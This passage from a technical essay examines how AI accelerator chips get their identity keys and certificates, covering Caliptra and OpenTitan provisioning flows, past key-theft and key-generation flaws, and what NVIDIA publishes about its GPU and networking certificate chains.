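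Making the key as early as wafer sort would be awkward in Caliptra. Once the chip enters the manufacturing state to get its seed, it can't return to the open test state, so the maker couldn't use the full set of internal test circuits to test it after packaging. Waiting for the certificate may be better than losing those tests.

Injection also makes recovery possible, since a manufacturer that keeps a copy of each secret can restore it if a customer loses a database or a chip has to be replaced. This is useful for secrets that both ends of a connection need. An identity key that only signs hardly needs it, because a manufacturer that loses its records can read the public key from the chip again, and a replacement chip can get a new identity.

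### Thefts of outside copies

In February 2015 The Intercept reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the American and British intelligence agencies NSA and GCHQ had broken into the network of Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards. Each SIM contains a secret key, and the phone company needs the same key to recognise the card and encrypt its calls, so Gemalto had to send its customers files of keys. According to the report, the agencies searched the e-mails and file transfers of SIM makers and phone companies and collected keys in bulk.

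After an investigation, Gemalto concluded that the two agencies had probably carried out an operation against it in 2010 and 2011. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale, because by 2010 it was already using a secure transfer system with most customers. How many keys the agencies got is still disputed, but their method did not require physically examining the SIM and worked regardless of how well the SIM protected its key.

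A verifier needs only the public half of an accelerator's identity key, so, unlike with SIM keys, nobody has to send customers files of secrets. If the chip makes its own secret, an intruder who reads every e-mail between the factory and its customers would find only public keys and certificates. The Gemalto case is much more relevant when the factory injects secrets, especially if they travel between companies or stay in a log after the chips have left the factory.

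The 2011 theft from RSA involved copies of secrets that the manufacturer had kept. RSA's SecurID tokens displayed a number that changed every minute or so, computed from the time and a secret seed. The customer's login server held the same seed and computed the same number. In March, RSA disclosed that intruders had taken information about SecurID. In June, it confirmed that someone had used that information in an attack on Lockheed Martin, the defence company. It offered to replace customers' tokens. Former employees told Andy Greenberg for a 2021 Wired article that the intruders had taken seeds from a server where RSA kept backup copies after sending the seeds to customers.

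The thieves wanted the same copies that made recovery possible, and those copies endangered tokens that had left the factory long before. The case doesn't show that any accelerator maker keeps copies. But a maker that says it injects secrets and then deletes them is promising that no copies remain in backups, logs or crash reports, as well as in the HSM, and a buyer can't check that by examining the chip.

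### When the chip makes a bad secret

A chip that makes its own secret usually does so once, in the factory, soon after power-up. If its random number generator is working poorly at that moment, any resulting weakness in the secret is permanent.

Suppose a fault leaves only 32 bits of real randomness in the seed, so that there are about 4.3 billion possible seeds. An attacker who knows the fault and the design can compute the public key for each seed until one matches the certificate. At 1,000 keys a second on each processor core, 100 cores would need about 12 hours to try them all. For Caliptra, the attacker would also need the obfuscation key, which is another reason not to use the same key in every chip.

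The manufacturer might notice such a severe fault, because it should expect about one pair of chips with the same public key among 100,000. A milder fault would be harder to spot. With 48 bits of randomness, the chance of any duplicate among 100,000 chips is about 1 in 56,000, yet 10,000 cores could try every seed in less than a year. Statistical tests on the output don't help much, because a good cipher can expand a short, guessable seed into bits that look random. Richardson points out that a device may have no verifiable random number generator, and cites a failure that researchers found by surveying public keys and then used to attack the private ones. A saboteur could also build such a weakness into the circuit.

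A good generator is not enough if the code that uses it is flawed. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues described such a flaw, known as ROCA, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*. It affected a software library from Infineon that made RSA keys on smart cards, security keys and the TPM security chips in many computers. RSA needs large random primes, which are slow to find on a small chip. The library saved time by trying only numbers of the form

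*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of many small primes, and *k* and *a* are random. None of these candidates is divisible by the small primes in *M*, so the chip wastes less time on numbers that aren't prime. But they are also a tiny fraction of the primes the chip could have used.

If *M* were only 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7), the formula would exclude three quarters of the large primes. A large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12. For a 2,048-bit key, the formula used the product of the first 126 primes as *M*, which excluded nearly all large primes. Nemec and colleagues estimated that recovering a 2,048-bit private key from its public key would take at most 100 years on one processor core, and an attacker could divide the work among thousands of cores.

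Anyone could quickly detect the flaw from a public key, because multiplying two such primes gives a number whose remainder also follows the pattern. By the time the flaw was discovered, the library was in many products, including some with security certifications and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

The same mistake would not occur in Caliptra, because neither of its signature schemes requires finding large primes. The elliptic-curve keys on the affected cards were also safe, and Estonia switched its cards to them. But an error in on-chip key generation can do damage on the same scale in accelerators, because it affects every chip with the same code, whereas a thief who copies injected secrets gets only those of the chips that passed through one factory while he had access. If the faulty code is in read-only memory, the maker can't correct it. Caliptra's public code at least lets outsiders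 look for such an error before the chips are made.

### Reading the secret while the chip makes it

Test equipment is designed to look inside chips, so it could be used to copy a secret that is meant to stay there. In its manufacturing state, Caliptra disables the internal test structures but leaves debugging available, so it relies on wiping its secrets whenever debugging starts.

A less obvious way to steal the seed is through the engine that moves data between Caliptra and the rest of the chip. The start-up code uses this engine to carry the new seed to the fuse controller. Testers can also reach it through the debug port during manufacturing, and CHIPS Alliance tells designers to verify that nobody can use it to read secrets. If the designers missed a case, someone with a modified test program could record every seed, and the factory's records would still correctly show that each chip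 had generated its own.

### Mixing inside and outside randomness

Caliptra's third option combines a number from the chip's generator with a value supplied during manufacturing. CHIPS Alliance does not name a method for combining them. The simplest is XOR, which would make the seed *a* XOR *b* if the chip contributes *a* and the factory contributes *b*.

Provided *a* and *b* are independent, the seed is at least as hard to guess as the better of the two. Take any value *x* that an attacker might guess. For each possible *b*, the seed equals *x* only if *a* happens to equal *x* XOR *b*. So

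P(seed = *x*) = Σ P(*b*) × P(*a* = *x* XOR *b*) ≤ the probability of the likeliest *a*

and the same argument works with *a* and *b* exchanged. If *a* is perfectly random, it doesn't matter whether *b* is random, constant or chosen by a criminal.

How much mixing helps depends on who is attacking. If the chip's generator is weak and the HSM is good, an outsider still has to guess the HSM's strong number, but a dishonest HSM operator already knows it and only has to guess the chip's weak one. Mixing protects against a weak generator or a dishonest operator alone, but not against both together.

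The condition that the inputs be independent is easy to violate. If the chip reveals *a* = 1011 before the factory sends *b*, someone at the factory who wants the seed to be 0110 can send 1101, because 1011 XOR 1101 is 0110. That person can then give the next chip the same seed in the same way. The chip must therefore not reveal *a*. A rigged chip that receives *b* before choosing *a* could also cancel the factory's contribution and produce a seed its designer knows.

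A factory can catch a rigged chip when the keys are elliptic-curve keys. The key pair is a secret number *a* and a public point *aG*, where *G* is a fixed point on the curve. The chip first sends *aG*, which commits the chip to *a* without revealing *a*. The factory then sends a random number *b*, and the chip uses *a* + *b* as its private key. The factory can check that the new public key equals *aG* + *bG*, which confirms that the chip used the factory's randomness. This check doesn't work directly for Caliptra, because the chip decrypts the seed and puts it through further one-way calculations before producing a key pair.

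Caliptra also lets the owner add randomness after delivery, which changes a second key beneath the identity key. That can help against someone who copied the device secret in the factory, but the identity key stays the same.

Mixing an internal secret with an external one requires little extra in a chip that already has a random number generator and a connection to an HSM. CHIPS Alliance requires the internal generator anyway in the mode where Caliptra controls its own fuses. For an accelerator, mixing seems better than plain injection in almost every respect, provided the chip's number stays inside. The main drawback is that the factory can't prepare certificates in advance, because it can't know the public key until the chip has contributed its number.

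### Can anyone check where a key was made?

Estonia's rules required the chip on each identity card to generate its own private keys. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card: Security Flaws in Key Management* (2020), Arnis Parsovs examined certificates from the country's public repository and reported that the manufacturer had sometimes generated keys outside the chip. In several cases it had put the same private key into different people's cards, which allowed them to impersonate each other. Two cards with sound random number generators would practically never generate the same key independently.

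The cards worked normally, and their holders could not tell that anything was wrong, so a requirement for on-chip generation protects keys only if the factory follows it. A manufacturer may be tempted to break the rule just to save time, without meaning any harm, because a smart card takes a long time to find RSA primes and an ordinary computer finds them almost at once. An accelerator's elliptic-curve keys are quick to compute, so its manufacturer has less reason to break the rule for speed, but other reasons remain, such as preparing certificates in advance.

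Parsovs could find the problem because Estonia publishes its certificates and because RSA keys can carry traces of the software that made them. On a card with the flawed Infineon library, even a key without the flaw would have been suspicious, since the chip could not have made it. Elliptic-curve public keys normally carry no such traces. An outsider with enough accelerator certificates could still search for duplicate keys and catch a factory that had put the same secret into two chips. But if the factory injected a different random secret into each chip and kept copies, the certificates would look exactly like those of chips that had made their own secrets.

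## How a test floor decides which keys to certify

A chip that generates a sound key pair for itself still needs the manufacturer's certificate authority (CA) to sign the public key. Until then, the chip has no certificate and can't prove what it is. The CA receives the public key in a message from a test floor, often in another company's building, and has to decide whether the key came from a real accelerator.

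The signature on a certificate signing request (CSR) proves only that the sender has the private key, not that the key came from a chip. Caliptra's start-up code signs each request with the identity key it has just derived, according to CHIPS Alliance. But a technician could make a key pair on a laptop and sign a request that looks just as good. If the CA signed everything the tester sent, he could get as many certificates as he liked without stealing a secret.

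*A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025), an earlier draft of the same survey of factory methods, lists three ways a CA can fail: it wrongly signs a certificate, someone learns its private key, or the manufacturer loses access to the key. A wrongly signed certificate does less damage than a leaked key because the CA doesn't have to start again. But the manufacturer has to notice the mistake first, and nothing in the certificate reveals it.

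### From a blank die to a signed certificate

Caliptra ties certification to the chip's lifecycle state, a setting in fuses that determines which test and debugging features work. A chip can only move forward through the states, and most of the moves in the factory require a token, which works like a password. The provisioning guide from CHIPS Alliance gives roughly this order:

| State | What works | What the tester does |
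|---|---|---|
| Raw | Only the circuit that changes the state | Sends the first token |
| Test unlocked | All test and debugging circuits | Checks the die and burns the later tokens into fuses |
| Manufacturing | Limited debugging, no internal test structures | Has the seed burned, collects the CSR and gets it signed |
| Production | No debugging without a signed authorization | Ships the chip |

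The first token is a constant in the circuit, so it is the same for every chip. Someone who stole a tray of blank dies and knew this token could unlock them all. Caliptra's arrangement matches the one in OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* because its lifecycle controller derives from OpenTitan's, as Trippel, Munjal and colleagues note in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*. The later tokens are stored in fuses and can differ from chip to chip. OpenTitan lets the manufacturer decide whether the test tokens differ, and requires a unique token only for reopening a chip that a customer has returned.

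The chip uses these tokens to check that the tester has permission to proceed. None of them helps the CA, which needs information about the chip itself.

For that, Caliptra 2.0 uses another shared secret, *A*, a 512-bit key that both the chip and the CA's hardware security module (HSM) hold. Once the seed is in the fuses, the tester sets a bit in a register to ask for a CSR. The start-up code derives the chip's two key pairs, writes a request for each, and computes an authentication code, or tag, over the whole package:

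tag = HMAC(*A*, requests)

HMAC uses a secret key, here *A*, to compute a hash of a message, called a tag. Nobody without *A* can compute the right tag for a new or altered message. The tester reads the package, about 8 kilobytes, out of the chip and forwards it to the HSM, which recomputes the tag with its own copy of *A* and signs the certificates only if the two tags match. If the technician puts his own public key into the request, the old tag no longer matches and he can't compute a new one.

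The tester can then store the HSM's two signatures, of 96 and 4,627 bytes, in ordinary memory, since they aren't secret. At start-up the chip rebuilds each certificate from the signature and some details in its fuses. Finally, the tester sends the token that permanently moves the chip into production.

That last step also protects *A*. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra loads *A* only in the manufacturing state, so an accelerator in a data centre can't authenticate a new request, whatever its owner does to the software. If the line shipped a chip still in that state, the chip would load *A* every time it powered up, and its owner could try the voltage and laser attacks that worked on the RP2350. Debugging doesn't expose *A* either. CHIPS Alliance specifies that the hardware then replaces *A* and the device secrets with a fixed value, which is all ones by default. The HSM will reject tags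 made with that value unless someone has loaded the same value into it.

Caliptra 1.0 had no such key, so the HSM could check a request only against the signature inside it. An attacker on the route could pass that check with a request he had signed himself. Chip vendors could still protect the route, but they had to design their own method.

Even in version 2.0, the tag doesn't prove that a chip's serial number and key are unique, or that its wafer was ordered. The request includes the manufacturer's serial number, which the chip reads from fuses that the tester burned earlier. The tag confirms that the chip contains that number, but the tester may have burned the same number into chip 18. If somebody has given both chips the same seed, their requests both carry valid tags for the same public key, and the CA will notice only if it keeps a list of the keys it has signed. A chip from an unordered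 wafer also contains *A*, so its request passes too.

### Who else could know the authentication key

The chip's designer sets *A* late in the design, as with the obfuscation key that hides the seed. But CHIPS Alliance doesn't offer the option of taking *A* from a PUF. Using a PUF would be awkward because the HSM needs the value before it receives anything from the chip. So *A*, as described, is a class key.

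Like any class key, it can therefore leak through the design files or when a laboratory traces the circuit. The HSM at each test site also needs a copy, so an attacker could steal it there too.

In one respect a leak of *A* is worse than a leak of the obfuscation key. A thief with *A* can write any number of convincing requests on a laptop without a chip, whereas a thief with the obfuscation key still has to read a seed out of each chip he wants to imitate. But the thief with *A* also has to deliver his requests to the HSM, which should be on an isolated manufacturing network. The check fails if one person has both *A* and access to that network, or if two people who have one each cooperate, for example someone at a laboratory abroad that has recovered *A* and a technician at the test site.

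The maker can't change *A* in chips whose circuits already contain it. It can put a new value into the next revision of the masks, but until those chips arrive, it must either stop the line or have the HSM keep accepting a key that the thief also has.

A maker could instead burn a different authentication key into each die at wafer sort and send the list to the HSM. A stolen key would then allow only one forgery, rather than the thousands possible with a stolen class key. But the wafer tester would see every key, and the list would have to travel between companies, like the files of SIM keys that intelligence agencies reportedly looked for at Gemalto. Neither approach is obviously better, but per-die keys probably suit a maker that trusts its wafer-sort site more than its ability to hide a constant in silicon.

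### OpenTitan's provisioning appliance

OpenTitan solves the same problem with the HSM-backed server on its factory floor, called the provisioning appliance, which runs only signed software. A cloud service checks the appliance's identity, then sends it the encrypted secrets it needs to sign certificates under the manufacturer's intermediate CA keys. The service also sends it a list of device identifiers, which another appliance can collect at wafer test. The appliance at the packaging plant can therefore have the dies' identifiers before the dies arrive.

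A chip that generates its own secrets sends out its device identifier, its new public key and a tag. According to OpenTitan, the tag depends on a key that only the chip and the appliance have, and both obtain that key from a shared "authentication function". The appliance checks the tag, signs the certificate and sends it back with a tag of its own, so the chip can reject a certificate from anyone else. The chip's software then derives the identity key again and compares the public half with the certificate. This should catch a tester that has given chip 17 the certificate meant for chip 18.

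In this flow, the chip generates all its device secrets itself, but the certificate still depends on a secret that the chip and the appliance shared beforehand. A better random number generator wouldn't remove that dependence. A fresh random number makes a good device secret because nobody else knows it, but for the same reason the appliance can't use it to verify where it came from. Someone the CA trusts must have put something into the chip earlier, or recorded something about the chip.

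OpenTitan's public documentation leaves out how the authentication function works, so an outsider can't tell whether its key is the same in every chip. The designers assume that the foundry and the packaging plant don't collude, which suggests that the foundry could learn something useful.

OpenTitan orders the steps differently from Caliptra. Its hardware blocks the most important secrets from being written while the chip is in a test state, so the chip moves to an operational state before it gets its identity. In the production version of that state, debugging and the internal test structures are already off, which makes it harder to look inside the chip while it generates its secrets. Caliptra personalizes the chip in the manufacturing state, with some debugging still available, and disables it afterwards.

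OpenTitan also mixes the lifecycle state into its keys. If a customer returns a chip and the manufacturer reopens it for debugging, the chip derives keys that don't match its certificate, so the manufacturer can't use it to impersonate the customer's device. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the device identifier also goes into the chip's identity, so an operator who copied the same secrets into two chips with different identifiers would get two different keys. In Caliptra, the identity key depends only on the device secret, not on the serial number.

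### Signing on the spot or from a list

Caliptra's guide and OpenTitan both describe an HSM that responds while the chip is on the tester. In Intel's flow, a tester reads the keys at wafer sort, and a separate facility later certifies them from lists. Chowdhury and colleagues call such a list a manifest. It contains each die's public key and details such as its unique identifier, and the sender signs it with a key that the facility already trusts. The facility turns each entry into a CSR and passes it to a CA, whose root key can be kept in HSMs at a site with no network connection. A customer can also supply its own CA.

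In this flow the CSR comes from the facility, so the CA relies on the manifest. The manifest's signature shows who sent the list and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that each key on the list is in a chip. Chowdhury and colleagues mention no authentication code from the chips, so someone who could add a line to the file before it was signed would apparently get a certificate for a key on a laptop. Their paper is a short overview, and Intel may well check more than the paper describes.

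| | HSM on the test floor | Central facility |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | The tester needs an answer at once, but only over a local network | Files can travel in batches, if the certificates return before a later test |
| Signing key | In a building the chip's maker may not control | In a building chosen for security |
| Quantities | Each site sees only its own chips | The facility can compare lists from every site with what the maker ordered |
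| Dies that packaging ruins | Get no certificate, if signing waits for final test | Already have certificates, if the keys came from wafer sort |

An HSM protects a signing key from being copied, but it can't identify who is requesting a signature. Someone who controls the tester doesn't need the signing key if he can get the HSM to sign for him. Moving the HSM to a central facility puts some distance between it and the tester, but he can still try to send the facility a false list of keys.

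Richardson writes that signing with an offline key can take days, and possibly weeks or months if several people have to bring physical keys to a locked room. Staff under pressure may then build a shortcut, which can leave the key less safe. A common compromise is to keep the root key offline and use it only to certify a second CA key, which stays online and signs every day. OpenTitan's appliance follows this pattern and can also hold messages for the cloud services when the outside connection drops, so the production line doesn't depend on the internet.

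Central lists are especially good at exposing clones. Suppose somebody burns the same seed into chip 17 at one plant and into another chip of the same design at a second plant. If both chips derive the same key, each plant's HSM receives that public key once and signs it. Only someone with both plants' lists can find the duplicate.

The case in the last row of the table creates an opportunity for theft. Suppose 10,000 dies pass wafer sort and get certificates, and the packaging plant reports that 300 of them failed. If the report is true, 300 private keys are gone and their certificates do no harm. But if 20 of those chips work and the plant has kept them, it has 20 accelerators that carry genuine certificates and appear on no invoice. The facility can prevent this by revoking the certificate of every die the plant reports as lost, but only if somebody tells it about each one.

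A maker can use both tags and lists. The HSM can still check Caliptra's tag a week later, so testers could save the tagged requests and send them to a central facility in batches. The facility would then have evidence from the chips as well as the totals from every site. Accelerators are expensive and made in much smaller numbers than SIM cards, so this seems worth the extra handling.

### When the buyer signs the certificate

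The CA need not belong to the chipmaker. Trippel and colleagues, who work at Google and Microsoft, distinguish three cases for Caliptra, and the test equipment collects the CSR in all three.

| Case | Who provisions the seed | Who signs the certificate | What arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor is also the owner | Owner | Owner, at once or later from a secure database | A chip whose whole history the owner managed |
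| A vendor builds for one owner | Vendor | Owner, when the chips arrive | A chip with a seed and no certificate |
| A vendor builds for the open market | Vendor | Vendor | A chip with its identity complete |

A cloud company that designs its own accelerators could run the provisioning machinery itself and trust its own records when deciding which keys to certify, though the machines may be in a contractor's plant.

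In the second case, the vendor sends the owner the list of CSRs by a secure route and ships the chips separately. The owner can then check that the keys match the chips that arrived, which a CA in the factory cannot do. When a chip arrives, the owner can have it sign a fresh challenge and look for its public key on the list. If someone swapped the chip in transit, its key won't be there. If a technician added an extra request to the list, no chip will match it, and an owner who signs only for chips he has tested will never certify that key. He still depends on the vendor to have shipped real chips and kept no copies of their seeds.

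A buyer on the open market gets none of this. The chip arrives with the vendor's certificate on it, so the buyer relies entirely on what the test floor did. He can later add his own randomness to a second key, but he still can't tell whether the vendor certified the right key.

The ranking is almost reversed for an outside verifier. An export inspector checking what is in a data centre learns little from a certificate signed by the data centre's owner, since an owner who wants to deceive the inspector can certify any key. The inspector needs a certificate from someone with no stake in the result. In the first two cases, the vendor or some third party would also have to certify the key.

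### Limiting what one site can do

If the vendor signs on the test floor, it can give each site its own intermediate CA key, certified by the root. A verifier that checks the certificate chain can then tell which site's key signed the chip's certificate. Caliptra's fuses also have a 16-byte field for the identifier of the manufacturing HSM. Because the tester writes that field, it is more useful for tracing mistakes than for catching a dishonest plant.

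Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions goes further in Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*. He argues that each hand-off, from wafer to die to package to board, should produce a signed certificate that refers to the previous one. The foundry would issue the first under the chip designer's CA. Each company would then have to account for what it received, though a false first certificate would still mislead every later company.

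A maker can also set a quota on how many certificates a site's HSM may sign. Suppose it expects 50,000 good chips from a site and allows 50,000 signatures. If only 48,000 chips work, a dishonest operator can use the remaining 2,000 signatures to certify forged keys or surplus chips, and every working chip will still get its certificate. If the maker instead releases signatures in batches of 1,000 as it receives test results, fewer than 1,000 are left over, but the production line stops whenever the next batch is late. CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide sets no quota and leaves the security of the factory's machinery to the manufacturer.

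A quota limits the number of signatures, so someone has to decide what counts as a new signature. A chip whose certificate fails to write may send another request with the same public key. If the HSM counts every request, legitimate retries use up the quota. If it counts only keys it hasn't signed before, retries don't use any of the quota, but each new forged key still does.

Logs help the maker account for the keys signed within the quota. OpenTitan's injected flow includes a note that the manufacturer should put a rising counter in each package the appliance sends to a chip. A gap in the numbers would mean a package is missing from the records. The maker can also compare the foundry's count of good dies, the HSM's count of distinct keys and the number of packages shipped. If 9,700 chips left the plant and the HSM signed 9,760 keys, the maker should be able to find 60 chips that failed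 after signing; if it can't, there may be 60 forgeries. The comparison works only if the companies reporting the numbers don't collude to falsify them.

Revoking a site's key invalidates every certificate under it, nearly all of which belong to honest customers. For a maker that ships a million chips a year from four equal sites, the damage from one compromised key depends on how finely it has divided the work:

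| Each CA key signs for | Certificates lost if the maker revokes one key |
|---|---|
| The whole company, for a year | 1,000,000 |
| One site, for a year | 250,000 |
| One site, for a month | About 21,000 |

If keys change every month, the people who guard the root must certify 48 site keys a year instead of four. A maker that ships far fewer chips might accept a longer interval.

After a site's signing key is stolen, the maker can't use certificate dates to revoke only those issued after the theft, because the thief can write any date he likes into a certificate. The site's log is more useful. If the thief copied the key and signed elsewhere, his certificates aren't in the log, and the maker can reissue certificates for the keys that are. If he sent false requests to the site's own HSM, the log lists them alongside the genuine ones in the same format. Losing a site's key can also be disruptive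 even if nobody steals it. Richardson points out that a CA that has lost its key can't sign a new revocation list, and once the old list expires, verifiers that insist on a current one will reject every identity under that CA.

Giving each site its own signing key limits the damage if one of those keys is stolen, but not if *A* leaks, because every site that makes the same design needs the same *A* in its HSM. If *A* leaks from one plant, the HSMs at the other three will still accept a request made with it on a laptop, even if the maker revokes the first plant's CA key and closes the plant.

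## What accelerator makers disclose about their identity keys

A buyer can work out what to ask about an accelerator from the published procedures for Caliptra and OpenTitan. The main questions are where the accelerator's secret came from and who signed its certificate. NVIDIA has published some of this information for its data-centre GPUs, and rather more for the network equipment that connects them.

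### The key in the H100's fuses

The H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU with full support for confidential computing, which hides a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the servers. Customers should check a GPU before sending it their data, so the GPU needs an identity. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney, 2023), describes an elliptic-curve key pair that is different in every H100 and a device certificate that chains to NVIDIA's own certificate authority. A verifier can get the certificate from the GPU, or use an identifier embedded in the chip to look it up with NVIDIA's device identity service. It can also check online whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate.

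Nertney writes that each H100's private key is burned into its fuses. NVIDIA keeps the public key, but "all copies of these private keys are destroyed during the manufacturing process."

In Caliptra, the fuses hold a random seed from which the chip derives its key pair. According to Nertney, the H100's fuses hold the identity key itself. This is practical because an elliptic-curve private key is just a random number, here about 384 bits long.

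Nertney doesn't say where the key was generated, but his remark about copies is the best public clue. It suggests that a machine in the factory generated the key and injected it, because a key that had never left the GPU would have no outside copies to destroy. However, he may have meant the temporary copies that a chip leaves in its registers and working memory when it makes its own key. If the key was injected, which seems more likely, an H100's owner depends on a deletion that nobody outside the factory can check.

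NVIDIA keeps the public keys, so it could search them for duplicates, but this would not reveal whether someone had copied a private key to a laptop.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) updates the white paper to cover Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. It still describes a key "fused onto the GPU", but it drops the section on attesting the GPU, which contained the sentence about destroyed copies. NVIDIA may just have wanted a shorter document, so the omission is weak evidence that anything changed in the factory.

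Both editions exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that NVIDIA's design is meant to resist, so it matters a lot whether the fuses hold the private key in encrypted form. If they don't, a laboratory that managed to image them would have the identity key immediately, whereas someone who images Caliptra's fuses still needs the obfuscation key.

### Which processor can reach the key

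Besides the cores that do the arithmetic, an H100 contains a few processors for security and management. NVIDIA has published little about these processors. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together a description of them from patents, NVIDIA's white papers and talks, and their own experiments. They modified the open parts of NVIDIA's driver to record its exchanges with the GPU. The GPU firmware is closed, so they could not observe what the security processors did with a key.

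They report that the identity key goes into a fuse during "silicon manufacturing" and that only one processor, SEC2, can access it. The timing agrees with Nertney, though "silicon manufacturing" could mean either wafer sort or final test. The claim about SEC2 has a weaker basis. An earlier version of the work, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), explicitly attributes it to NVIDIA's patents, and a patent can describe a design that the company never built.

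NVIDIA, however, said in a conference talk that a different processor, the FSP, handles attestation. Gu and colleagues think the work may have moved from one processor to the other as NVIDIA's designs changed, and they consider the difference unimportant for security because users have to trust both anyway. In their account of the certificates, the device certificate represents the permanent start-up code of a third processor, the GSP.

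The difference could matter a little more to someone worried about extraction, because SEC2 accepts work from ordinary user software through NVIDIA's CUDA driver. If SEC2's firmware can read the identity key, a bug in that firmware might expose it. The same bug would do less harm in a safer design, where the firmware can only have the hardware sign with the key. Nobody outside NVIDIA seems able to tell from the driver alone whether the firmware can read the key.

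### The GPU's certificate chain

The certificates are easier to study because the GPU and driver must send them to any verifier. Gu and colleagues intercepted them on an H100 and found a chain of five certificates.

The GPU supplies two of the five certificates. One is the device certificate, which covers the fused identity key. The other covers an attestation key, which the GPU derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and the attestation key signs the GPU's reports. Nertney says the GPU regenerates the attestation key at every full reset.

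NVIDIA's driver supplies the rest of the certificate chain: certificates for the "Provisioner" CA that signed the device certificate, the GPU model, and the root. A verifier discards the driver's copy of the root and uses its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it.

A verifier can therefore see that a CA called the Provisioner certified the GPU, but not who operates that CA or whether its signing key is at NVIDIA's headquarters or on a contractor's test floor. There may be only a few provisioners, since NVIDIA distributes its driver widely. If every factory had its own provisioner, the driver would have to carry a certificate for each and pick the right one, which is possible but less convenient.

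### What NVIDIA publishes about its network equipment

NVIDIA gives more detail about certificates for network adapters and for switch trays, which connect GPUs within a rack. **None of the documents in this part is about a GPU**, and NVIDIA may certify its GPUs differently.

A switch tray contains a TPM, a standard security chip that comes with a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. According to NVIDIA, the TPM holds the tray's attestation key, which is certified through three layers of certificate authorities (CAs). NVIDIA's central security service manages the root, and the second layer is at NVIDIA's headquarters. The third layer consists of CAs for provisioning facilities, with multiple instances for the manufacturing sites, and these CAs certify the trays directly.

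For the newer VR NVL switch tray, NVIDIA publishes the certificates themselves: a root, one second-layer certificate and four third-layer certificates numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. The list gives no locations. If the numbers follow the same scheme, an outsider could still sort trays by the facility that certified them without knowing where the facilities are. The gaps in the numbering suggest that NVIDIA has retired, reserved or not published some other certificates.

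The tray's TPM also contains an endorsement key certified by the TPM's manufacturer. NVIDIA lists the key's purpose as proving ownership of the TPM. A facility could use it to check that an attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM before signing anything. Caliptra handles the same problem with an authentication key shared by the chip and the HSM, whereas relying on the endorsement key shifts some of the trust to the factory that made the TPM.

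Network adapters get their certificates differently again. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain of six certificates for the ConnectX-9. The top three come in the device's firmware image, the fourth goes into write-protected memory during manufacturing, and the adapter generates the last two each time it starts. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the same arrangement for the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. If every adapter of a model gets the same firmware image, the third certificate, unlike the switch tray's, is probably not specific to one factory.

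| Layer | H100 GPU | Switch tray with TPM | ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Root certificate, from the driver | Root CA, managed centrally | In the firmware image |
| Second | Model certificate, from the driver | CA at NVIDIA's headquarters | In the firmware image |
| Third | Provisioner certificate, from the driver | CA for a provisioning facility | In the firmware image |
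| Device | Device certificate, from the GPU | Certificate for the attestation key | Written during manufacturing |
| Made by the device as it runs | Attestation certificate | None listed | Two certificates at each start |

The third row doesn't establish whether the GPU's Provisioner is also a CA inside a factory. The chains have the same shape, but NVIDIA evidently handles that layer in more than one way, even within its networking business, and the GPU's chain resembles the adapters' at least as closely as it resembles the switch tray's.

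The documents for the GB200 switch system come closest to disclosing who has known the private key. In them, NVIDIA states that each key is "only known to and accessible by" the part that uses it, which is stronger than Nertney's wording about the H100. But this describes the finished product, and it would also be true if a factory had injected the keys and then deleted its copies.

Whether buyers can rely on their own CA depends on the part. The ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 have spare slots for a customer's certificates. NVIDIA says the external root-of-trust chips on its switch trays don't support attestation certificates from anyone else.

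Neither Nertney's white paper nor the certificate chain that Gu and colleagues extracted shows who runs the signing step for the GPU or where it takes place. NVIDIA lists a set of certificate policies on the website for its device identity service. Such policies normally state who may request a certificate and how the CA's operator protects the signing key, so they are the obvious place for a buyer to look before asking the company.

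### Caliptra and the other makers

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra together, but the announcement doesn't commit any of them to putting it in a particular chip. A company could use Caliptra in server CPUs for years before adding it to an accelerator, or add it to a new accelerator while still selling an older one without it.

AMD's backing for Caliptra is not enough to establish how its Instinct accelerators get their identity keys. The same caution applies to NVIDIA. In Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, the H100's start-up and attestation run through NVIDIA's own security processors.

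Google and Microsoft have published more, since their engineers wrote Caliptra's provisioning guide. Both companies design their own accelerators, Google's TPUs and Microsoft's Maia chips, and could program the seeds and sign the certificates themselves. But the guide sets out choices for any Caliptra user and doesn't describe either product.

Google's other root of trust, OpenTitan, is a separate chip whose certificate can identify the board or server that contains it. For a verifier to identify a TPU on the same board, the TPU would need its own key or some other secure link to the OpenTitan chip.

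Intel's engineers have described a factory flow that accepts keys made on the chip or outside it, so a buyer of an Intel Gaudi accelerator can't tell from that description which kind of key the device has. The engineers' praise for PUFs doesn't establish this either.

Neither Amazon, which designs the Trainium accelerators, nor Intel was among the companies that announced Caliptra. This is only weak evidence that they don't use it, because anyone can adopt the open design.

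These sources don't confirm that any particular accelerator now on sale contains Caliptra, or identify a data-centre accelerator with a PUF. Axiado, which describes supplying a PUF's output to Caliptra, makes security chips, and Microchip's documents concern a microcontroller. NVIDIA's description of the H100 suggests that it uses fuses rather than a PUF.

Even if a maker confirmed that its accelerator contains Caliptra, the buyer would need to ask which version, because the first protects the signing request less than later versions do. The buyer would also need to ask whether anyone has ever held a copy of the seed outside the chip.

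### One identity for several dies

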